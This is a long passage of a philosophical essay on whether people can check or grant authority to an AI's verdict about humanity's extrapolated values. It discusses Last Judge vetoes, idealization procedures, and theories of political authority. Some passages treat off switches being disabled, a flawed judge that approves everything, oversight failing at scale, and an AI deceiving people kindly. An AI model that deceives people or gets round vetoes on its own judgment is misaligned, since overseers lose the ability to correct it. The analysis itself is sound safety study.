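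Of the 560 verdicts the judge lets through, 540 are right, or about 96%. She has cut the chance of acting on a wrong verdict from 10% to 2%. But 36% of all verdicts are right ones that she stops, and about 82% of the verdicts she stops are right.

A stop is therefore a good reason to wait and investigate, but a poor reason to conclude that the verdict is false. This judge stops 4.5 right verdicts for every wrong one, so her veto is worth having only if acting on a wrong verdict would be more than 4.5 times as bad as stopping a right one. If a wrong verdict could kill everyone and a stop would cause a few years' delay, the veto is clearly worthwhile. The case for it is weaker if a stop means losing a good future permanently or letting a more reckless project act first.

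False alarms can also lead people to disable the veto. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a sensible team that fears a dangerous rival and disables its off switch because the switch keeps triggering, apparently by mistake. With the numbers above, the team would usually be right to suspect a false alarm, but disabling the switch would also remove its protection against the wrong verdicts.

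Trying again is less drastic. If the attempts were independent and had the same odds, three tries would raise the chance of an approved verdict from 56% to about 91%, and the chance of acting on a wrong one from 2% to about 3.3%. But the attempts would not be independent if the judge objected to the right answer itself. She would reject it every time, so only a wrong verdict could pass.

The average rejection rate also doesn't show which right verdicts the judge rejects. Suppose half of the right verdicts are close to what people already believe and half are surprising, and she rejects 10% of the familiar ones and 70% of the surprising ones. Her overall rate is still 40%, but three-quarters of the right verdicts that pass are familiar, and most of those she rejects are surprising ones that could have taught people something.

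### Letting the contributors' extrapolated values vote

A judge with better values might reject fewer of the surprising verdicts. Arbital describes a scheme that replaces the living judge with idealized versions of the people who contributed to the project. The scheme responds to the fear that most of humanity might remain selfish even after a reasonable extrapolation. For example, 90% of people might want to have rights themselves but be allowed to create artificial people and hurt them, and they might want this strongly enough to outweigh everyone else's objections.

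The scheme has three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It deletes any concern the extrapolated people have about a later check, so that the prospect of a vote can't influence the result.
2. The AI extrapolates the contributors, giving more weight to those who contributed more. They vote yes or no on the first result but can't amend it. The AI removes any thought that a later option might be better, so they consider only whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they vote yes, the AI acts on it.
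3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any way of deciding that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider what to do.

Arbital defends the exclusions in the third stage as poetic justice. Someone who thinks it acceptable to override others can't consistently complain when others override him.

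No living person has to look at the future, so nobody faces the Greeks' temptation or the danger of viewing the simulation. The AI's extrapolated versions of Greek contributors might also no longer want glorious deaths in combat.

But the contributors' vote is also the AI's prediction of how certain people would vote after idealized reflection, and nobody can compare it with a real vote. If the AI misunderstands reflection, it may get both the verdict and the vote wrong. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong verdicts in the table come from a flaw that also makes the AI predict that the contributors would approve them. Even if the vote catches 80% of the other 40, it lets through 68 wrong verdicts, compared with 20 for the judge whose mistakes were unrelated to the AI's.

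*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* gives an example of a shared flaw. Designers plan to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto, but they misunderstand what a human mind is. Their procedure uses details of Steve's neurons to produce a mind that is not really an extrapolated Steve. This mind sees the mistake and dislikes the AI's goal, but it is even more uncomfortable about blocking a project that humans started, because it did not come from a human itself. It therefore approves everything. The AI has no reason to object, since the mistaken definitions are part of its instructions.

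The essay argues that one obvious remedy, requiring the extrapolated judge to approve of the procedure that produced it, can make matters worse. If the same mistaken assumption lies behind both the AI's goal and the judge, a judge who understood the mistake would reject the procedure and so fail the requirement. The designers would be left with a judge who couldn't see the problem. The essay compares the off switch to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless, and doesn't conclude that the designers should give up the switch.

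### Fixed limits and continuing control

Designers could instead rule out some actions in advance. Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. An AI following CEV alone would deceive people if it concluded that idealized people would approve of a kindly deception, but the standard would forbid this however confident the AI was. Yudkowsky resisted adding a bill of rights to CEV because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. A short list gives designers fewer chances to make such mistakes, but it would not block most wrong verdicts, since an AI can honestly and competently pursue a goal that people would reject.

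*SIAI CV critique* argues for continuing interaction between the AI and humanity instead of calculating a final collective volition in advance. People could then object to what the AI had actually done, which is easier to judge than a preview of a distant future. Yudkowsky thought the programmers must eventually set the AI irrevocably in motion and lose their special role. Continuing control would avoid that moment only while people could keep up with the AI. According to *Superintelligence 25*, human oversight might work while a team briefly supervises one AI, but would be of little use in a world with trillions of AI agents, each smarter and faster than a person.

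## Why being told the answer may not replace reflecting

An AI could accurately tell a person what she would value after ideal reflection, and she might still not value it. So the AI's accuracy may be the wrong thing to check, because even an accurate report about a wiser version of her doesn't determine what she values now.

### Learning and becoming

In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would debate what matters before committing to a particular future. He suggested it might take 10,000 years. By 2026 some researchers thought AI could shorten it to months or even weeks. Torges (2026) argues in *How long is the long reflection?* that AI can speed up only part of the process.

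Torges calls one part of reflection learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs on questions that have a factual answer. AI can produce evidence and arguments very quickly, and people can accept its findings at once even if understanding them takes longer. The other part is becoming, which means changing what one values and how one decides. He thinks this takes experience and practice, so it happens at the pace of a human life.

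Torges imagines an AI that scans his brain, runs a vast number of simulations of him and reports how they turned out. It might tell him that with more reflection he would want as much as possible of a certain crystal structure, that with enough meditation he would see the world as already perfect, or that a more whole version of him would give up his thirst for revenge. It might also tell him that he would recognize a moral truth that requires replacing everything he loves with supercomputers full of extremely happy beings. Even if every report were accurate, Torges would still not value the crystal and would still want revenge, because he would not have lived through the experiences that changed his simulated selves.

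Torges's examples are less alike than he suggests. People who want revenge usually also want a good life, so they already have a reason to listen when an AI tells them that revenge is making their life worse. But nothing they care about gives them a reason to want the crystal. So Torges's point is weakest for short-distance verdicts, where hearing the explanation is most of the reflection, and strongest for long-distance ones.

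### Predicting a choice

An AI might instead predict what someone will actually choose. Torges points out that the person hears the prediction before choosing, so it has to remain true afterward. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to stop eating meat, and an AI tells her what she will do. Her choice could depend on the announcement in only four ways.

| How Ana responds | Announcements that would come true |
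|---|---|
| She stops, whatever she hears | "You will stop" |
| She continues, whatever she hears | "You will continue" |
| She does what the AI predicts | Either one |
| She does the opposite | Neither |

If Ana's choice doesn't depend on the AI's prediction, an accurate prediction only tells her what she would have done anyway. If she does whatever the AI predicts, the AI makes the decision for her by choosing what to predict. Torges concludes that neither kind of prediction speeds up her own reflection.

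This argument is sound for predictions of real choices, but a claim about idealized reflection is different. If the AI tells Ana that she would give up meat after ten years of study, that can be true whatever she does today, and she may have had no other way to find out. Being told could save her the ten years if she has good reason to follow the person she would have become. The dispute is therefore about how much authority that hypothetical person has over her.

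Torges argues that if Ana left the decision to an AI, she would still have to choose which AI. One might pursue what she would come to value, another might follow moral facts she dislikes, and a third might serve her present values. An AI could tell her which she would pick after reflection, but she would then have to decide whether to follow its answer.

### Which version of a person?

Torges credits the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with the argument that no idealization procedure is privileged. Carlsmith is criticizing idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some idealization procedure. On this view, her idealized self makes things valuable for her by valuing them, rather than discovering that they already were.

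Joe Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This enhanced Joe wants a world of tiny mirrored machines with light bouncing between them in intricate patterns. The machines compute something that the present Joe has no concepts for, and the enhanced Joe can only say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. The present Joe could create either that world or a world of happy puppies, and the enhanced Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

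By assumption, Carlsmith would agree with his enhanced self if he went through the same changes. But he can't tell whether that self has seen something precious or has become an alien with no claim on him. Checking the AI's prediction wouldn't help, because he already accepts that it is accurate.

The problem arises because people have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, which the procedure has to turn into coherent values. It wouldn't arise for a robot with the goal "make paperclips" written in one part of its program, because engineers could give the robot more knowledge without changing the goal. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure.

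Designers could choose the reflection procedure without consulting the person's own attitudes. The most promising option is to give her full information, which would prevent mistakes such as drinking petrol because she thinks it is gin. But two fully informed versions of her might want different things because they learned the same facts in a different order. Full information also doesn't determine how she should settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Designers could add calm or empathy to the procedure, but they would be relying on their own values in deciding that a calm judgment is better than a passionate one.

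Designers could instead ask her how she wants them to idealize her, much as Yudkowsky's definition refers to "the people we wished we were". She may have no settled answer. If she wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't, designers would normally remove the cruel desire, but Carlsmith asks why a desire about desires should automatically win. This approach also treats her present opinion about procedures as final, so she might choose one that locks in her current mistakes before she learns anything.

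The remaining option is to use the procedure she would choose if she were idealized. This is circular, because designers must first decide how to idealize her. They could require only that the resulting person approves of the procedure, but someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well describe the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. If ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years, he can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't think for a billion years.

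Carlsmith accepts that all reasonable procedures might give the same answer, in which case the choice between them wouldn't matter. Even partial agreement would be informative. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to spend its resources eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake.

Carlsmith still denies that full agreement among his idealized selves would bind him. When a friend worried that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and its values. This is the most disputable step in Carlsmith's argument. The friend would need a reason to side with his less informed self, and his better-informed selves would already have considered and rejected that reason. Carlsmith can reply that they may have rejected it only because they stopped caring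 about what the friend cares about now.

### The ideal adviser

Philosophers met similar problems decades earlier, when they tried to define what is good for a person. Someone may want to drink from a glass because she doesn't know that it contains bleach, so full-information accounts define her good by what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. But a fully informed person has different needs. The blogger crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She would benefit from looking up the showtimes, but her fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up.

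In 1986 Peter Railton avoided this difficulty by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what her fully informed and rational self would want her to want in her actual situation. Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011) illustrates the advantage with an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned to love proving theorems. The informed self's desire for a hard mathematical problem has little to do with the laborer's good, but as an adviser he could recommend something that suits the laborer's own life.

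Critics doubted that anyone could be such an adviser. David Velleman argued in 1988, against a related theory by Richard Brandt, that the way people represent the same facts can affect what they want. For example, a death toll and a photograph of a victim may represent the same famine but move people differently. So giving someone all the facts may not lead to one definite set of desires.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that some lives can't be compared from a single point of view. A review in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service explains her argument by contrasting the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Picking licorice over peach leaves a person's tastes as they were, but a person choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is choosing which feelings to develop and which to stifle, and she can't fully appreciate both lives at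 once.

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) considers an adviser who lives every possible life, forgetting each one before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life from a new point of view may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the adviser insane. Advisers based on the same person at different ages might also disagree. And an adviser used to near-perfection might judge that the actual person would be better off dead, just as people might judge that they themselves would be better off dead after severe brain damage.

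Shemmer adds that Railton never says what standards the adviser should use. If John wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often, that doesn't show that doing so is good for the neighbor. An adviser might likewise want things for the actual person that do her no good. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for her.

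Some of these objections have good replies. Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that Sobel's argument assumes an adviser who never makes a mistake. Without that assumption, an adviser can compare lives imperfectly and still be useful. crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, who started from different ages and developed along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain. No version would have to live every life or undergo amnesia. But the outcome would depend on which versions take part. If most possible lives would drive the person mad, most of the versions in a random selection would be insane. Someone would also have to choose the voting rules, so Carlsmith's problem would remain.

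Rosati also noted that a person might reject the advice because the adviser is "not really her". Rosati wasn't sure how strong this objection was, since an adviser could still have authority by addressing the concerns that led the person to seek advice. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (1997) defends the full-information account by counting people's ideals among the things that motivate them. For example, someone who already wants to become more patient has a reason to listen to a patient version of herself, but few people have ideals that would give them a similar reason to listen to a galaxy-sized brain.

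### Evidence that does not decide

A theory that defines a person's good has to be right in every case, but a method for finding out what that good is can be useful even if it sometimes fails. crazy88 and the co-author therefore treat extrapolation as evidence about what someone values. The Arbital page *Extrapolated volition* gives an example. A man asks his friend for orange juice, but she finds only lemonade and brings him that because she thinks he would want it if he knew. Her guess is probably right, but he can still say that he would rather have water.

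However, evidence has to be evidence of something. *Against utilitarianism* quotes an argument by David Enoch about a watch. People keep a watch's batteries charged because they want it to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct, and nobody would have this reason to charge the batteries. Similarly, idealizing a person makes sense if better thinking helps her track a truth that doesn't depend on her thinking. Idealizing subjectivists deny that there is such a truth, so they need another reason to prefer the idealized answer.

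Moral realists don't face this difficulty. If there are moral facts, an AI could report one just as it could report a distance. Torges replies that people might learn the fact and not care about it, or find it abhorrent. That is a good reason to expect resistance, but the report would be just as accurate. A legislature can ban a cruel practice because it is wrong even if some of its members feel nothing for the victims.

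*Extrapolated volition* tries to preserve facts about what is right without relying on an independent moral reality. On its account, "right" refers to the output of a fixed logical function, which starts from a person's current values and takes into account the arguments that would change her mind. A pill that made her want to kill people wouldn't make killing right, because the function would stay the same. If a trustworthy AI told her that after some thought she wouldn't want to eat cows, she would learn something about whether eating cows is right. But the function also has to separate valid arguments from those that merely change minds, by standards that people would endorse. This raises Carlsmith's question again, because someone has to decide which version of those people sets the standards.

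Refusing all advice from better-informed selves can also do harm. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She could learn this by marrying him, but she would be better off hearing it beforehand. As with refusing to defer to a moral expert, the delay may also harm other people, for instance if a society waits a generation for its members to come to care about them.

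### Checks that still matter

The objection does not apply to checks on factual claims. Someone about to drink from the glass of bleach can have it tested, and the result matters to her whether or not moral realism is true.

People can also ask whether the facts required a change of values or only allowed it. Shemmer imagines a person whose fully informed self converts to a religion, although the evidence permits conversion without requiring it. The informed self may want the actual person to convert too, but that alone doesn't give her a good reason to do so. An AI that predicted such a conversion could also tell her whether other equally informed versions of her didn't convert, and why. If some didn't, she would know that the choice is still hers.

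Shemmer proposes that an adviser should give only advice that he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. This rule makes it more important to check the AI's reasons, because the person would use them to make up her own mind. Enhanced Joe's plan would break this rule if nobody Carlsmith had good reason to trust could follow the case for it.

Checks for honesty and accuracy also remain useful. Torges thinks AI can help people change as a mentor, coach or friend would, by encouraging, teaching and warning them. Someone deciding whether to take a mentor's advice needs to know that the mentor is truthful about where it leads. Designers still need to look for definition errors.

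If Carlsmith is right, no check can show that a procedure was correct for a particular person. At most, checkers could confirm that a stated procedure, applied to certain people, would lead to a certain result. Each person would then have to decide how much weight to give that result, and people could reasonably decide differently.

The difficulty is greater for humanity as a whole. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies contain deep disagreements that no argument can remove, and stay together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. They reject the idea that a society has a hidden objective that everyone's better self would endorse. If they are right, an AI that searched for humanity's shared values could find a real answer on some questions but would have to take a side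 on others.

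## Why authority may depend on a public procedure

Suppose an AI correctly works out that people would give up farming animals after ideal reflection, but nobody can confirm this. The government trusts the AI and orders every livestock farm to close. The farmers could admit that the AI may be right and still ask what entitles the government to close their farms on the AI's word.

The farmers might be disputing the government's authority, its legitimacy, or both. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) says that a state has authority if its commands can give people a moral duty to obey, and legitimacy if the process behind its commands makes it morally permissible to issue and enforce them. If the government had no authority here, the farmers would have no duty to close merely because it told them to. If it also lacked legitimacy, it would wrong them by sending in the police.

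### Knowing better and being in charge

A doctor may know that a patient needs surgery, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy, and he replies to the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The fallacy is tempting in politics because most people never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority seems to need another basis.

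Estlund gives the example of religion. If knowing the truth gave people a right to rule, the followers of the true religion could rule everyone else, including people who don't realize it is true. To prevent this, he requires that a justification for coercion be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy and vicious views don't qualify, so someone who thinks his race should rule the others can't block a justification by objecting to it. But a view can qualify without being true, so atheists could block the justification for a law based on Catholic doctrine even if the pope knew God's will directly.

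The farmers' doubts seem to qualify easily, since a person can doubt an uncheckable prediction without being crazy or vicious. Supporters of the AI might answer that its verdict is the farmers' own view, because they would accept it after reflection. *Public conception of political authority* describes a legitimate authority as one that acts "in our name" and not merely "for us", under rules that reflect citizens' perspective. But no citizen yet has the perspective of someone who has reflected for a thousand years. If only that person's acceptance counted, every correct verdict would pass automatically, and the requirement would protect nobody alive now.

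Some critics think that only true objections should be able to defeat a justification. Estlund replies that people who care about truth should also want the truth about justification, which may be that some mistaken objections count. His reply answers the critics but doesn't prove them wrong, and much of the dispute about AI verdicts depends on who is right. If mistaken objections don't count and the AI is correct, the farmers' doubts can't defeat the government's justification.

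### Better than a coin toss

Estlund doubts that a fair procedure is enough to make democratic decisions binding, although relying on fairness alone might avoid arguments about truth. Estlund points out that tossing a coin is also fair, since it treats everyone equally by giving no one any influence over the result, and it is much cheaper than an election. Yet hardly anyone would accept laws made this way. Estlund thinks this is because people expect voters to do at least somewhat better than chance.

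According to David Estlund's epistemic proceduralism, a decision has authority if it comes from a procedure that tends to get things right and that all qualified points of view can accept. The procedure must do better than chance and better than any other acceptable procedure, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate one overall.

Estlund models authority on the jury trial. A jailer who is privately sure that a prisoner is innocent should not unlock the cell after a proper trial, and a neighbor who is sure that an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him. These duties hold even if the jury made an honest mistake. They would not hold if courts chose whom to convict at random, so verdicts get their authority partly from the trial's tendency to find the truth. Similarly, someone whose taxes are unjustly high may still have to pay them if a working democracy aired and answered her objections,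 even if the answers were poor.

Suppose a coin gets a question right 50% of the time, an assembly 65% and an AI 95%, but nobody can confirm the AI's figure. Someone who cares only about fairness has no reason to prefer the assembly to the coin, and someone who cares only about correctness would choose the AI. An epistemic proceduralist rules out the AI because people can reasonably doubt it, then prefers the assembly to the coin. If people could confirm the AI's 95%, that doubt would disappear, and the same theory might favor the AI.

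Even if an authority is reliable, we still need to explain why people have a duty to obey it. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority binds people as though they had consented. For example, if someone proposed jury trials in a society without courts, and everyone could see that trials would convict the guilty more often than the innocent, it would be wrong to refuse to accept them. The farmers have no comparable evidence about the AI, so it is hard to see why it would be wrong for them to refuse.

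But nobody can check how often assemblies reach the right answer to deep moral questions either. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each of 1,001 voters is independently right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 99.9% of the time, but if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 0.1% of the time. We can't use the theorem to tell which case applies. Estlund also thinks it does not fit real democracies, and he relies instead on the more modest benefits of discussion, in which people can correct one another's errors. Discussion visibly helps with factual mistakes and contradictions, but its value is much less obvious if all the participants share a moral blind spot.

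### Helping people do what they already should

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the AI's supporters a better argument. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting her will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that authorities serve people by helping them act on reasons they already have. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, sets out his two main conditions:

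- Under the normal justification thesis, people must be likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they treat the authority's directives as binding than if they try to follow those reasons directly.
- Under the independence condition, complying with those reasons must be more important, on the matter in question, than deciding for oneself.

Placani illustrates the conditions with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the club to run well but has no strong feelings about toys, so she does better by following the rule than by working out a policy herself. The rule replaces the reasons the board has already weighed, so she doesn't weigh it alongside them or reconsider whether inflatable slides are dangerous.

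If farming animals is wrong, the farmers already have reasons to stop. An AI that reliably recognizes such wrongs would help them act on those reasons, whatever they think of it. It could therefore meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet. People may lose little by letting a board set a rule about water toys, but deciding for themselves how to live matters much more to them.

Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority meets both conditions. Otherwise, he says, their belief in its authority is "haphazard". They don't have to check every directive. The yacht club's members, for example, can see that the board manages the marina well. An AI that set speed limits could earn authority in the same way, since people could use accident figures to check whether its limits worked. People have no comparable way to check whether an AI is reliable about ideal reflection,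 so on Raz's account its verdict would not bind the farmers even if it were correct.

Without this requirement, the AI might have legitimate authority over the farmers even if nobody could tell. But a government that acted on the AI's verdict would be right only by luck, because it would have had the same evidence if the verdict had been wrong.

Placani doubts that people can always know whether Raz's conditions hold, even for ordinary authorities. There may be no common scale for weighing better compliance with the right reasons against the value of deciding for oneself, and it may be vague what those reasons are. Both problems are worse for ideal reflection. If different idealization procedures lead to different values, people can't tell whether obeying the AI helps them comply with the right reasons until they choose a procedure.

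She also argues that the first condition gives people a reason to act as if an authority were legitimate, but not to believe that it is. Raz could answer that an authority that meets his conditions is legitimate, so this objection seems weaker than the other two.

Other critics think Raz leaves out what is special about democracy. Rondel's *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) argues that the service conception can't explain why democratic decisions might give people reasons to comply that don't depend on the decisions' results. Scott Hershovitz's *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* also denies that the normal justification thesis captures when a democratic authority is legitimate.

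*Political authority and expertise* quotes a slogan from Raz's critic Stephen Darwall, "No preemptive reasons without the standing to hold accountable". A preemptive reason replaces a person's own reasons, as the yacht club's rule does. A financial expert might choose someone's investments better than he can, and he would be foolish to ignore her, but she couldn't hold him accountable for disobeying. On Darwall's view, an AI that is merely wiser than the farmers is in the expert's position, so it can give them excellent advice but has no authority to give them orders.

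### Judging rulers by results

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, the philosopher Richard Arneson holds that people should choose between democracy and autocracy according to which produces better outcomes. *An argument against a basic right to democratic say* summarizes one of his reasons: people differ greatly in political skill and in how hard they try to work out what justice requires, so giving everyone a say is justified only by its good effects, such as preventing corrupt elites from abusing power.

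The case of farmed animals makes this view hard to dismiss. If farming them is a terrible wrong, Estlund's requirement means they must endure it until someone has answered the farmers' doubts. The animals have no vote and gain nothing from a fair procedure, while the farmers profit from the delay.

Instrumentalists would still have to judge the general practice of imposing verdicts that nobody can check, because governments with wrong verdicts would use the same power. Suppose ten governments each impose such a verdict, and a correct verdict does one unit of good while a wrong one does two units of harm. If four verdicts are correct, the practice does 4 units of good and 12 of harm, so an instrumentalist would forbid all ten, including the four that would have helped. If nine are correct, it does 9 units of good and 2 of harm, so she would allow it. Her answer depends on how many verdicts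 are correct, and nobody knows that number.

She would also need to show that people must obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can consistently think that democracy is the best way to make decisions and deny that people have a duty to obey its decisions. Likewise, someone can consistently think that an AI makes better decisions than any democracy and deny that people have a duty to obey it.

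### Rule by algorithm

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) extends Estlund's worry about rule by experts to computers. Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

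Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space. The workers know that this makes the warehouse more efficient, but they can't find anything without the software. Danaher thinks such general knowledge is not enough when a state uses force. If software selects people for tax investigations, they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses. He admits that algorithms can bring large benefits and may sometimes be less biased than officials, so he does not recommend simply resisting them.

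*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* objects that opacity matters only when it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations, and that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations. This might excuse an AI that governed alone, but the officials who close the farms still have a duty to hear the farmers' objections.

Juries give us a better reason to doubt that people must understand how a decision-maker reasons. English and American jurors usually announce a verdict without giving reasons, so nobody outside the jury room knows how they weighed the evidence. But the public knows how the court chose the jurors, what evidence they heard and how a defendant can appeal.

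In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks for roughly this kind of openness from AI. Lazar distinguishes what a powerful person decides from how she decides and who gave her the right to decide. The wisdom of a decision concerns only the first. For the other two, reasonably competent citizens must be able to find out whether those who govern them follow proper rules and have proper authorization.

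Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notify them in secret and keep no record. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up litter, and neither of them can show whether he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town selected its constables but failed to give them authority.

Officials could meet many of Lazar's demands without explaining an AI's inner workings. They could publish the definition of ideal reflection the AI used, the data it started from and the law that authorized the AI's use. They could also report whether small changes in the data would have reversed its verdict. But Lazar also thinks that people facing an adverse decision should be able to see the reasons for it and defend themselves. The farmers can't do that if no human can understand the reasons.

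Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most people would rather take an effective drug that nobody understands than a less effective one that doctors understand. He replies that clinical trials can measure how well the drug works, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, who want them to get better. Governments that use AI often lack both advantages. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he would be rearrested, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Similarly, nobody can observe what people would value after ideal reflection to check a prediction about it.

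Lazar also compares a society that relies on opaque systems to someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. He thinks this person is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison doesn't quite fit a good AI, which would not succeed by luck. But people who had to follow the AI without being able to check it would be in much the same position as the horoscope reader.

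Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" differently, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that those in power exercise it rightfully. In this sense, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis. Social media companies, for example, gave people a much wider audience but faced growing anger about who had put them in charge of public speech. Meta set up a court-like Oversight Board. Abiri thinks such bodies can help justify how a company moderates posts, but not the amount of power it has.

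This is mainly evidence about what people will accept. People sometimes accept rulers who have no right to rule, so public belief can't settle Estlund's question. Some of Abiri's remedies would still help with both acceptance and the right to rule. He wants recognized public bodies to write the rules for AI and impartial reviewers to hear challenges. Where the authorities can't explain each decision fully, he suggests public principles and short letters in plain language. But a short, plain letter telling a farmer that he would have agreed after a thousand years of thought would give him nothing to challenge.

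An appeal may also come too late to fix a problem in how the system was set up. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of outcomes and procedures from the legitimacy of structure, which concerns who sets a system's goals and who has a voice in its development. An AI might recommend job applicants from every group at equal rates even though its developers excluded disabled people from its design. For a verdict about ideal reflection, structure includes who defined the reflection and whose values it started from. If one company decided both, a court that checked only whether the AI followed the definition could not correct this.

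### A correct order and a mistaken vote

We can test these views with two versions of the farm example. In the first, the government acts on a correct verdict and closes the farms without explanation. In the second, a fair assembly holds hearings, answers objections and then makes the mistake of voting to keep the farms open.

| What gives a decision authority | Correct order without explanation | Mistaken vote by a fair assembly |
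|---|---|---|
| Fairness alone | Does not bind | Binds |
| Correctness alone | Binds | Does not bind |
| Raz's service conception | Binds only if people can know that the AI meets his conditions | Binds if people can know that the assembly meets them |
| Best results | Depends on the effects of letting governments impose such verdicts | Depends on the effects of obeying assemblies |
| Epistemic proceduralism | Does not bind | Binds, within limits |

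In the first case, Lazar thinks that the farmers may have no valid complaint about a justified outcome, but that everyone else in the political community has one, because they share the right to decide who exercises power over them and nobody consulted them.

In the second case, an activist who believes the AI's verdict is in the same position as Estlund's jailer. She shouldn't break into the farms and free the animals, but she doesn't have to think the assembly was right. Estlund says a democratic procedure gives people reasons to obey its decisions but not especially strong reasons to believe they are right, so people can form their opinions about justice from whatever sources they think best. The activist could cite the AI's verdict in a campaign to change the law.

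The activist's duty to obey has limits, which Estlund leaves open. His overtaxed citizen can still live a decent life. If the AI is right, the assembly has voted to let billions of animals suffer, and its decision may be too unjust to bind anyone. So the activist can't know whether she has to obey without knowing whether the AI is right. Epistemic proceduralism works well for moderate mistakes because people can obey without settling who is correct, but it gives much less guidance when one side says the mistake is an atrocity and nobody can check whether it is.

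### The AI as the assembly's adviser

Supporters of the AI could avoid much of this by letting an assembly decide whether to follow its advice. The order to close the farms would then come from a body with the right to give it, and the AI would need no authority of its own. Assemblies already rely on economists and engineers whose calculations most members can't follow.

The members could reasonably say that they had chosen the definition of ideal reflection, had seen evidence that the AI applied it, and thought the advice worth following, but they still could not say from their own knowledge that the verdict was correct. If they published it as an established finding, they would be vouching for a claim they had not checked.

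They would also become responsible for the values built into the definition. Lazar argues that when officials act in the public's name, the public shares responsibility for the values they act on, so officials have to bring hidden value judgments into the open. Suppose the definition specifies what people would think about animals if they had more empathy. An assembly that adopts it has already taken a side in the argument about animal farming, and its members should defend that choice in public.

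If the members approve everything the AI recommends, the procedure is right exactly as often as the AI is. Nobody knows how often that is, so the votes give an epistemic proceduralist no further reason to accept the procedure's decisions. The votes make the procedure more reliable only if the members sometimes reject advice for good reasons.

Danaher doubts that people can review complex algorithms in this way. Most citizens and judges would need specialists to explain the system and would rarely feel able to contradict them, so rule by algorithm would become rule by experts. He also notes that when humans and computers play chess as a team, top-ranked players can be a handicap because they are too inclined to second-guess the computer. If the same were true of moral advice, an assembly would get the best results by giving up the judgment that made its approval worth having.

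Chess players learn when to defer to an engine by seeing who wins. An assembly never sees whether an AI was right about ideal reflection, so it has no similar reason to stop second-guessing the AI. The assembly could treat the advice as a reason to hold hearings, look for arguments that its members can judge, and try a change in one region before extending it nationwide.

An assembly could also change its mind. Lazar compares authorization to consent, which people must be able to withdraw. If the assembly closed the farms and the AI's advice came to look mistaken, it could reopen them. It could not reverse a decision to start the kind of AI Yudkowsky described, which its programmers would eventually set running permanently. No later vote would matter, and the people who voted to start that AI would be consenting for everyone born afterward.

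## Can judges recognize moral arguments they could not have made?

An assembly that looks for arguments its members can judge must be able to tell good arguments from bad ones, including ones none of its members would have thought of. People can do this in some subjects, as when a weak chess player follows the solution to a problem she could never have solved and sees that it works. Checking an AI's verdict through its reasons requires people to be able to do the same with moral arguments, but some people think moral reasons can't be checked.

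The best evidence comes from experiments on AI debate. The researchers chose questions with known answers so they could score the judges.

### Debates with an answer key

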